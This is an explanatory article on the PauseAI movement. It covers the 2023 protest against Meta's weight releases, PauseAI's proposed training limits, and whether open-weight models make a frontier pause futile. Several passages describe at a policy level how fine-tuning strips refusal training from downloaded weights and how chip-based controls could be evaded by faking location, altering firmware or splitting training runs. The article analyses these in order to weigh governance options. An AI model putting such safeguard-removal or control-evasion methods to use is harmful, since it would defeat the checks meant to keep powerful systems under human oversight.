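# PauseAI on open-weight models and whether a frontier pause can still work

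## What PauseAI asks for, and why released weights are said to defeat it

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to agree to an international treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he feared that such systems could lead to human extinction. Critics reply that a halt would come too late because capable AI models are already on public websites, where anyone can download them, and no government can collect the copies.

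### Two organisations with similar names

Meindertsma now chairs PauseAI's board, according to the group's *About Us* page. *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, a PauseAI newsletter from late 2025, introduced the new chief executive as a former machine learning engineer who had joined in November 2023 and later led the French chapter. PauseAI's charter (PauseAI, 2026) describes the group as a federation of local groups and national chapters that share one message but otherwise have a good deal of freedom. PauseAI has a presence in more than 15 countries but received less than $600,000 in total funding over three years, according to Da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, according to Goldman's *Pause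 AI and Stop AI* (2026) in Fortune.

PauseAI US is a different organization from PauseAI, founded and run by Holly Elmore. It has been a registered non-profit corporation in California since January 2024, and in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* Elmore calls it a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs. PauseAI listed it as a national chapter until around September 2026, when PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the current PauseAI US leadership. Readers' comments under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote part of the reasoning. PauseAI objected to attacks on the character of people in the AI field, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. The two organizations' main demands remain close. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she says the aim is an international treaty to pause frontier development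 until there is representative oversight and the work can continue safely. Elmore speaks for PauseAI US, however, so her statements about open models do not commit PauseAI.

### The demand

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group wants to ban only the development of more powerful general systems, and only until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. Almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. The ban would not apply to a program that reads medical scans.

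PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and gave numerical thresholds for what counts as more powerful. PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems" and called the pause temporary. In the 2026 charter, the pause lasts until binding international safety standards are in place, and PauseAI adds that it does not want AI development to stop for good. The pause could still be permanent if its condition for ending is never met. PauseAI (2024) says that the problem of making such powerful systems safe may have no solution, and that in that case nobody should ever train them.

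PauseAI asks for much more than the open letter that gave it its name. The Future of Life Institute published that letter in March 2023, and it gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The reference page *Pause Advocacy* says the letter called for a voluntary six-month moratorium on training systems beyond GPT-4. The AI companies ignored it. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until a condition is met, under a treaty backed by inspections and an international agency.

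PauseAI's texts are less clear on whether a country should act before the treaty exists. The group says in both its 2024 and 2025 proposals that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now". But Da Rui and Fournes write in 2026 that the group asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". This matters for the objection about released models because a pause in one country leaves far more developers outside it than a treaty would.

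### What a download gives, and what it does not

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. The weights start out close to random. The training program feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, whether or not the code and training data are also public.

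With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers. Users send requests and receive answers, and the company can filter the requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, the company can't do this for copies that others run themselves. *Beyond the binary*, a mid-2025 policy report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says open weights come with "no undo button". Hugging Face, the main public library for such files, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models at the time. If it deleted one, every copy already downloaded to a private disk would still work.

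Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. A developer usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusal, so the refusals are a pattern in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can weaken that pattern by training the model a little more on examples of compliance. The Centre for Future Generations says this further training, called fine-tuning, takes minimal cost and effort. The think tank also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally damaged a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and notes that standard tests often miss the damage. Filters that a company runs outside the model are not included in the download.

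Making a stronger model takes far more computation than running or adapting an old one. Models handle text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For a standard language model with N weights, producing one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations. Training takes about 6N operations per token of text, because the computer must also work out how each weight should change, so a training run on D tokens takes about 6ND. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training run takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and a thousand-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, so training takes as much arithmetic as about 45 billion answers. It also takes about 1.5 million times as much arithmetic as fine-tuning the finished model on ten million tokens.

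That gap is why PauseAI thinks governments can police training. According to the 2024 proposal, large training runs cost so much that authorities can find them by tracking the specialised chips. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) similarly estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would also need machines worth tens of billions of dollars, by his estimate. Someone running a downloaded model needs neither the experts nor the machines, and a ban on new training does not apply to them.

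### Four claims inside one objection

The futility objection is that a pause on frontier training achieves nothing because capable weights are already public or soon will be. It combines four claims, and evidence for one may not support another. For example, once a model's weights are on a million hard drives, nobody can recall them, but that is not evidence that someone can build a better model in secret.

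The claim that a pause "achieves nothing" should also be judged against what PauseAI wants to prevent. The group writes in its FAQ that it does not consider current models an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. It fears that companies which keep building stronger systems will eventually build one that is. By that standard, a pause is pointless if the dangerous system arrives as soon, and as surely, as it would have without one. If a pause delays that system or makes it less likely but leaves other harms of AI untouched, it is incomplete rather than pointless.

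Weights that are already public will stay public, so a pause cannot undo whatever harm existing models make possible. But this would make a pause pointless only if some model already available for download were capable, as it stands, of the catastrophe that PauseAI fears. The Centre for Future Generations had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but warned against treating that as evidence of safety. PauseAI's assurance that current models are not that dangerous does not settle the matter either, since it appears under a question about GPT-4 and each stronger release since then has needed a fresh judgement.

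People can also keep improving the weights they have. Fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove refusals. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often a stronger one, to pass on some of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Other improvements leave the weights alone and change how the model runs, for example by giving it tools or more time to work through a problem. PauseAI concedes in its 2024 proposal that some innovations of this last kind "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". A model that looked harmless at release may not look so three years later. These improvements would make the pause pointless only if cheap ones could bring a public model to the dangerous level without another large training run. If they level off below that, preventing the training run would still limit what public models can do.

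The claim about developers outside the pause is that companies in countries that refuse the treaty, or sign it and cheat, will keep training new models and publishing their weights, which nobody can then recall. The Centre for Future Generations lists commercial reasons to publish, such as making a rival's product cheap and common, as well as national ones. Mistral, the leading French developer, presents its open models as a route to French sovereignty in AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China were also mostly publishing their weights, though the think tank thought Beijing might later restrict this. Without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

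PauseAI accepts much of this. Its *Mitigating pause failures* says that if one country pauses, others will continue, and that the first artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most intellectual work that people can) might then come from a "non-cooperative actor". Da Rui and Fournes likewise write that a pause works only if developers do not train their systems beyond the treaty's reach. The critic must still show that outsiders would reach the dangerous level about as soon as the paused companies would have, and that no achievable treaty could bring enough of them in. How long open models take to match the best closed ones is part of the evidence for the first point. If outsiders reach that level years later, the pause will have delayed the danger by years. A harsher version of the claim is that a pause would be harmful, not just futile, because it would hand the lead to the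 least careful developer. That version depends on the further premise that the outsiders are less careful.

Finally, training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper as chips and training methods improve. In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI foresees a time when people can train potentially superintelligent models "for a few thousand dollars or less", perhaps on consumer hardware, and says that "we are in trouble" if that happens. Tracking chips would do little to stop training runs small enough to do at home.

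But this last claim is about timing. It makes a pause pointless only if training becomes too cheap to police before the pause has given researchers time to learn how to build such systems safely, or governments time to slow the fall in cost. PauseAI calls the fall exponential but gives no rate, and the rate matters a great deal. Suppose a dangerous training run would cost $1 billion today and becomes impossible to police once it costs $5,000. That would take about 18 years if the cost halves every year, but a little over five if it falls by 90% every year. The starting figure is also a guess, because nobody knows what the first dangerous run would cost.

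## 2023: the protest against Meta's release of model weights

In February 2023 Meta gave AI researchers free access to the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models. Within weeks someone leaked them online, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model, according to Guzman (2023) in Fortune. Meta said it would keep sharing its research anyway.

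In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, free of charge for "research and commercial use", according to Confino's *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023). This time people could get the weights without a leak. Meta published a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and a base version with no safety training, which people could use without having to remove any safeguards.

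### The protest and its argument

Holly Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. She had a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank, and had turned to AI only that April, after the Future of Life Institute's open letter and polls showing wide public support for regulation. PauseAI US did not yet exist as a company, and the press notice, published by insideHPC as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), described the organisers only as "concerned citizens", so the case against Meta was Elmore's own.

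Holly Elmore said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, that the Meta protest was the first she had ever run. She said 25 people came, though the interviewer had remembered ten. She timed it for the end of the working day so that protesters could talk to Meta's staff as they left. DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday".

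Elmore had announced the protest ten days earlier on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. In that post, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (2023), she called on Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, to take AI risks seriously and to take responsibility for the harms its AI causes. Only the demand about weights asked for a specific change. Her argument for it, put together from the post and the press notice, goes roughly like this:

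1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety measures.
2. Nobody can recall the weights if the model later turns out to be unsafe.
3. Meta's future models will have more dangerous capabilities.
4. So Meta should stop publishing weights before those models arrive.

The third step is a forecast. The notice supported it by citing research in which language models helped to scale up phishing, suggest cyberattacks and plan biological attacks. It also pointed out that developers were increasingly building models to act without a human in the loop.

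Meta could in principle test each model and publish only the harmless ones, but Elmore did not trust it to do so because of the views of Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist. By her account, LeCun had said he was not worried about bad actors obtaining powerful AI, even AI with superhuman abilities, and the company trusted that "good guy AIs" would beat "bad guy AIs". A company that believed this would have no reason to hold any model back. Elmore wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines and aircraft, requiring developers to make it safe before release.

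The demand about weights differed from a pause because it would restrict publishing models rather than training them. Meta could have met it in full by training a much larger model and keeping it on its own servers, which a pause would forbid. Some people supported one demand without the other. Matthew Barnett, a commenter under the forum post, planned to attend the protest despite being "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now", because he thought open releases would eventually help terrorists.

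The second step also gives rise to the futility objection. Meta could no longer recall LLaMA or Llama 2 by the time of the protest, and stopping its next release would not change that.

In the interview, Elmore came closer to an answer, arguing that a pause should start early, while existing models are still well short of the dangerous level. Someone who then broke the pause with "a bunch of loose compute" would still be far from building a dangerous model, whereas a pause that started near that level might fail at the first violation. She also expected a ban on frontier training to reduce investment in chips, leaving less computing power for violators to gather. But she conceded that training methods would keep improving, so enforcers would have to police smaller and smaller training runs, and she called this the most serious technical objection to a pause.

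This reply can answer the futility objection only if the models already released are far below the dangerous level. It is therefore hard to reconcile with the opening line of her forum post, where she called Meta's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe".

### The dispute over "unsafe"

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to that line the next day. He thought current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most people in AI safety worry about. Sceptics already dismissed the whole field by saying that today's models are harmless, and a protest that seemed to be about those models would invite the same reply. Ngo suggested that Elmore say clearly that she was protesting against Meta's policy because of what future models might do, and not object to the past releases. Readers gave his comment 125 points in the forum's voting and the post 114.

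Elmore rejected the distinction. She replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be more unsafe because of what the models themselves could do.

Ngo answered that she was using one word for two very different claims. Ngo expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and feared that in five or ten years every proposal to prevent an AI catastrophe would be less credible because earlier warnings had proved false. Others thought this standard was too strict for a protest. Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for animal welfare, doubted that the public would notice the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy, and thought precision mattered more in drafting laws. Another commenter argued that alarmism had probably helped the climate movement.

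Ngo's argument was the stronger one for deciding whether a pause can still work. Llama 2 may well have been unsafe in the sense that criminals could misuse it. But anyone could already download it, so pause advocates who call it unsafe without saying which danger they mean come close to conceding the critics' case.

A commenter using the name Prometheus objected instead to the choice of target. Prometheus wrote that three of the four major AI companies were trying to build the most powerful systems they could as fast as they could, while Meta lagged behind. This is a strong objection if the goal is a pause, because the first model to cross the danger threshold will probably come from a leading company, whether or not that company releases its weights.

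Elmore did give way on another point. An early version of her message had also accused Meta of free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community, since its models were not really open source. The charge had a basis in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term. It objected that an open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of users or field of work, and that Meta offered Llama 2 only to "some users under some conditions". Ngo pointed out that the protesters would then be attacking Meta both for being too open and for not being open enough. Steven Byrnes added that if Meta responded by fixing the licence, the protesters would have to complain that it had made things worse. "It is a confusing point, maybe too subtle for a protest," Elmore wrote, and she removed the accusation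 two days before the event.

### The press and the case for openness

Reporters took far more interest than Elmore had expected. She told The Inside View that she "almost couldn't handle" it, and suspected that many of them already wanted to say things about Meta. A second protest in October, aimed at the British government's AI safety summit, drew less attention. She concluded that a crowd outside a company's office makes a simpler story than a crowd in a park with a message for governments. She also decided that her protests had been too elaborate, and that "pause AI" was enough of a message without supporting documentation. She chose OpenAI, which did not release the weights of its leading models, as her next target.

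Coverage of the Meta protest gave the other side in a sentence or two. IEEE Spectrum reported the view that an open approach is the only way to make AI trustworthy, and DailyAI added that leaving the technology to a select few might be no better. Defenders of openness made their case more fully elsewhere. An open letter quoted in New America's *Responsible Use* called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can protect society. Its supporters wanted a wider range of security experts and developers to be able to examine the models. This argument works well for flaws that outsiders can find and the developer can then fix, but it is weaker when the danger comes from the model's capabilities, because changing the next version does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

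Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the BBC in July 2023 that warnings of catastrophic risk concerned superintelligent models that "don't currently exist" (Fortune, 2023). Ngo would have agreed about the models of the day. But Clegg was defending a release, and the harmlessness of one model does not show that Meta should keep publishing its successors.

After testifying to the US Senate, LeCun wrote that the free exchange of ideas, code and trained models was the reason AI had progressed so fast, and that it kept the United States ahead, according to IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed that openness brings the fastest progress but drew the opposite conclusion, comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. Anyone who wants a pause would side with Khosla, because if LeCun was right that openness speeds progress,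 publishing weights shortens the time available to make AI safe.

### Meta's later change of policy

Meta kept releasing model weights after the protest. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but he acknowledged on a podcast that a big enough jump in capability might make release unsafe. In February 2025 the company published a framework for handling severe risks, in which it accepted that some models might be too dangerous to release. Meta had promised at an international AI summit in Seoul to set such limits, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025).

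Zuckerberg went a little further in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, noted that Meta also had a commercial reason for caution, since rivals can copy and adapt a model whose weights are public. Zuckerberg had said the year before that this did not threaten Meta because it did not depend on selling access to its models.

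Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially in biology, according to Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company put the model without safeguards in its "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model would materially help an attacker. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and watch for suspicious behaviour over time. Such monitoring works only while the model runs on Meta's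 servers, which is roughly the point Elmore made in 2023.

The same report offers some support for critics of a pause. Meta tested for skills that could help someone use such weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tests and 50.0 on the biological ones, while an open model that Meta did not name scored 53.3 and 56.3. On that measure, keeping Muse Spark closed withheld some chemical ability, but no biological ability beyond what people could already get by downloading the open model.

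Meta resumed releasing weights in August 2026 with a small model, Muse Glimmer, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In October it released the far larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end desktop computers. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it was most likely Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the April model, with that training added. Meta also invited developers to fine-tune the model, but did not say in the announcement whether the new safeguards would survive fine-tuning. Elmore's objection to Llama 2 therefore applies to this model too.

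There is no sign that the protest caused any of these changes. Zuckerberg made his strongest case for openness after the protest, and Meta has since attributed the changes to its promise in Seoul, the prospect of superintelligence and its own test results. Meta also did not adopt the protesters' demand. It now decides model by model whether to release weights, a decision Elmore did not trust it to make.

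Withholding weights did not slow Meta's training either. A few days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Lambert placed it behind only Anthropic's best model on traditional benchmarks and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. In 2023 Prometheus had called Meta the wrong target because it lagged behind the leaders, but three years later Muse Wonder had brought it close to them.

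## 2024 and 2025: what the proposal texts say about training, release and publication

The 2023 protesters asked Meta to stop publishing weights, which would not have restricted its training. PauseAI's written proposal, by contrast, specifies which training runs a treaty should forbid and hardly mentions what a developer may publish.

In the October 2024 version, PauseAI asks for an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval for any new training run above a certain size, for example one billion parameters (weights). They would also need approval to deploy a model, after outside testers had checked it for dangerous capabilities. Under a stricter rule, developers could train the strongest general models only if the models' safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI does not think anyone can guarantee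 that today, so in practice this rule would pause the training of those models.

The stricter rule applies to a model that meets any one of these conditions:

1. It has more than 10¹² parameters.
2. Its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
3. Its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

In February 2025 PauseAI kept the two numbers and changed the third condition to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86% in 2023, so the threshold stayed roughly the same but became easier to check.

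PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains the reason for the third condition, which is that better data, better algorithms and new ways of running a model can all make a smaller model dangerous. PauseAI admits that a cap on capability is "tricky" to enforce, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Regulators can add up the operations in a planned training run in advance, but they learn the exam score only once the model exists, and by then a careless developer may have put it online.

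### Two open models measured against the limits

The estimate used earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens, is enough to check real models against these conditions. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and it is almost four times the limit.

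The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The usual convention for such "mixture-of-experts" models, which *UberWeb* (2026) follows in its estimates for open models, is to count only the parameters in use. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens:

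6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the limit, and the model also has fewer than 10¹² parameters, so only the capability condition applies. DeepSeek-V3 scored above 86% on MMLU, and the survey rates it as equal to or better than GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4. PauseAI does not say whether to count all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵, well over the limit, but the smaller figure is the better estimate because idle parameters do no arithmetic.

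DeepSeek trained its model with less than a tenth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B and reported much better results on mathematics, code and multilingual tests. The survey puts the cost of the training run at about $5.5 million. A limit on computation alone, set between the two models, would have blocked Meta's in July but allowed DeepSeek's stronger model in December.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that better methods will soon make any fixed limit outdated. They suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. The adjusted limit might have caught the models that came after DeepSeek-V3, but not DeepSeek-V3 itself, because that model would have been the evidence for lowering it. The paper is not a statement of PauseAI's policy,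 since Meindertsma is the only one of its eight authors listed under PauseAI.

Llama 3.1 405B was already public when PauseAI published the October 2024 version of its proposal, and DeepSeek-V3 was public before the February 2025 version. The proposal's limits apply to training, and both models had already been trained, so a pause could at most prevent stronger successors.

PauseAI does not say whether the limit covers all the computation that ever went into a model or only new computation. If past computation counts, Llama 3.1 405B is already over the limit, and every hobbyist who downloads and fine-tunes it breaks the treaty. If only new computation counts, anyone may train the model on another four trillion tokens, and perhaps then start a fresh count.

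*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would ban all training above 10²⁴ operations and further training of a finished model above 10²³, with monitoring from 10²². Under those rules DeepSeek could not have trained DeepSeek-V3. But fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on ten million tokens takes only about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, thousands of times below even MIRI's limit for further training. Limits on computation can restrict attempts to build a much stronger model from public weights, but they can't stop people from removing a model's safeguards.

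### Publishing weights

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version explicitly bans publishing weights. The closest rule lets developers deploy a model only if it has no dangerous capabilities. Putting weights on a public website probably counts as deployment, since it makes the model available to everyone, but PauseAI does not define the term. The agency would also need a different test for open releases, because it could not take back its approval once the weights were public. It would have to check what the model can do after fine-tuning, which PauseAI's text does not require.

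The omission stands out beside the *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, now PauseAI's largest funder. The institute asked for a pause on systems well beyond the state of the art and, separately, a ban on open-source publication of the most powerful systems unless they met "particularly rigorous" requirements.

Meindertsma's interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), suggests why PauseAI concentrates on training rather than release. He thought checks before deployment were not enough, because a dangerous model is already a risk on a company's server. Someone might leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA, or something might go wrong inside the lab. Testers might also miss a capability, and users might later add new ones by giving the model tools or long-term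 memory. Preventing training avoids the decision about whether to release the model. This is PauseAI's best argument on open weights, and it may be why the proposal contains so little about them. It does not help with models below the training limits, to which only the vague deployment rule applies.

Meindertsma also answered people who think the world would be safer if everyone had their own superintelligent AI. He expected such a world to be extremely unstable, since one owner might use their system to seize land or disable the others. He thought people who want AI's power widely shared should support a pause too, because it would give societies time to work out how to share it.

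Other parts of the proposal would affect open models without mentioning them. In both versions, PauseAI would hold a model's creators liable for crimes that people commit with it, which is a much heavier burden for a developer who cannot see what users are doing or cut them off. In the 2026 version, PauseAI would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system, including its instructions and the values instilled in it. This veto makes sense only if the weights stay private, because anyone with a copy could write new instructions and train in different values.

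Al Ramiah and colleagues address unauthorised release through "model locking". Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and the model would run elsewhere only if an oversight body supplied the key. They estimate that the necessary research would take one to five years, and note that the lock would not stop the developer from misusing its own model. It also would not cover weights trained on ordinary chips, including those of every model now public.

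### Chips and secret training

PauseAI proposes controlling chips to prevent secret training runs if countries ban large ones. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* puts the hardware behind GPT-4 at 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in all. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of modern AI chips. Governments could use these companies to keep hardware away from anyone who breaks the treaty. For chips already in use, PauseAI suggests that governments list the data centres that hold them and get the owners to install firmware that requires a licence.

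PauseAI acknowledges that owners can fake a chip's location, alter its firmware or hide its power use behind other industry, and that inspectors need the host country's consent. The supply chain may also widen. PauseAI notes that China's SMIC can make AI chips without ASML's best machines, though about three years behind and with many defects.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also found that developers could evade proposed limits on how many chips they can link together. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need, so developers can spread a run over many sites. They could also split it into smaller runs that each stay under a cap. Firmware-enforced licences could arrive within a year, but a well-funded violator might get around them. Tamper-resistant versions need several more years of research.

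PauseAI's boldest claim is that non-state groups are unlikely to gather enough resources in secret to train an artificial general intelligence "for at least a decade" after large technology companies can. It offers no calculation, but it quotes a figure from the AI researcher Nora Belrose that allows a rough estimate. Belrose said that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or rises sixteenfold in a decade. A training run that costs $1 billion at first would then cost about $60 million, which is still too much for most criminal groups. But if better methods also halve the computation needed each year, the cost after ten years would be about $61,000. The computation needed fell far faster than that between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, though a single pair of models is weak evidence for the long-run rate.

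A pause should itself slow the fall in cost, since fewer people would be working on better methods. PauseAI adds that people would have less reason to develop AI in secret if they couldn't build a business on it. Both points are weaker for governments. For states that refuse to comply, PauseAI suggests economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military intervention.

### Limits on algorithms and hardware

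The decade therefore depends on how fast training gets cheaper, and PauseAI wants to slow that down too. Both full versions of its proposal suggest limits on progress in chip design, lithography and new kinds of hardware such as quantum computers. They also suggest limits on publishing training algorithms and methods that make a finished model more capable. The main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which made training much more efficient.

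In 2024 and 2025 PauseAI compared this ban on publication to the one on illegal pornography. *Building the Pause Button* says that child pornography is illegal to make, distribute or possess, and that governments could treat dangerous AI software the same way. This is the closest PauseAI comes to a measure against copies already in circulation, because a ban on possession would cover them without a recall. But PauseAI applies the comparison to the software used to train and run models and does not mention weights. The comparison is also poor, because people can recognise an illegal image on sight and it has no lawful use, while a training method may be a page of mathematics with thousands of lawful uses. A second researcher may also find the same method independently. Many people would also regard a ban on publishing mathematics as an attack on free speech.

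By 2026 PauseAI was comparing the limits to those on dangerous research in biology. That is a better comparison, since biologists can withhold a particular result without closing the field. But someone still has to spot the danger before publication, and a reviewer in 2017 probably would not have seen it in the transformer. PauseAI says that limits on methods would be harder to enforce than limits on computation, because hardware is easier to trace than software.

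### Harmless models

Read literally, the limits catch many models that few people fear. A model with one billion parameters is small enough for a skilled amateur to train. *UberWeb* estimates that training the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 took about 5.4 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁵ limit. People also use many models that score above 86% on MMLU every day without disaster. Someone who wants a pause might reasonably refuse to campaign for rules this strict and prefer weaker ones that a government might pass.

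The figure of one billion is only an example, and it would trigger an approval requirement rather than a ban. PauseAI does not say what criteria the agency would use to approve or refuse such a run, so it is hard to tell how burdensome the requirement would be.

PauseAI defends the stricter rule with the argument Elmore gave in 2024, that an early pause leaves room for error. This is a good reason to set the limit low, especially when people can keep improving models they have already downloaded. It is a weaker reason to use a fixed exam score as the limit, because once the public can download many models that score 86%, banning another that is no better prevents very little.

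### Computation after training

The training limits have another weakness, which became clearer in late 2024. OpenAI's o1 gave better answers by reasoning for longer before it replied, and other developers soon used the same approach. The 10²⁵ limit does not cover this computation, so a developer could train a model that stays below every limit and then get much stronger results by letting it reason for longer.

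PauseAI recognizes the problem and cites o1 as an example. But its remedy is to limit the spread of new methods, which it considers the hardest part of the proposal to enforce.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by the research organisation Forethought, takes the objection further. Forethought expects that rapid growth in the computation spent on running models would derail rules based on training limits. It expects the same growth to help pause advocates by making open weights less important, because downloading a model is worth less if people can't afford the computing power needed to get the best results.

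DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a task that needs 100 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10²¹ operations. At the price per operation of DeepSeek's training run, that would cost about $12,000, and probably more in practice because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. A criminal group could pay for one such task but probably not for thousands.

Large-scale use of this kind needs many chips, so chip controls could limit it as well. The offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would stop a chip after a set number of operations, whether its owner was training or running a model. PauseAI's thresholds would need a new clause to cover this.

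Forethought is less sure what happens when developers use the extra computation during training, for example by turning a model's long reasoning into lessons for its successor. It raises the possibility of repeated rounds of self-improvement, which could start from a public model. It also expects heavier use of computation after training to reduce the need for power-hungry data centres. Inspectors would then have less to find in satellite images and electricity records.

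## 2026: whether the gap between open and frontier models still supports the argument

Treaties take a long time to negotiate, but PauseAI has argued that a pause could begin before one exists. According to PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to pause cutting-edge models, because China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind". Other countries could join a treaty "somewhat later".

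PauseAI probably wrote the undated page in 2024. The group calls a 2005 United Nations declaration almost 20 years old and cites a recent report for the US government that recommended several kinds of pause, probably the one the consultancy Gladstone AI published in March 2024. The page's argument fits poorly with Da Rui and Fournes's later rejection of unilateral pauses.

The case for starting with one country depends on the lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. PauseAI was comparing countries rather than open and closed models, but the strongest open models now come from China. Their lag is therefore a rough upper limit on how far China is behind, since Chinese companies may have better models that they have not published.

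### How far behind open models are

Most estimates of the lag compare the date a developer published an open model's weights with the date a closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model beat K3.1 Pro in the following month, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

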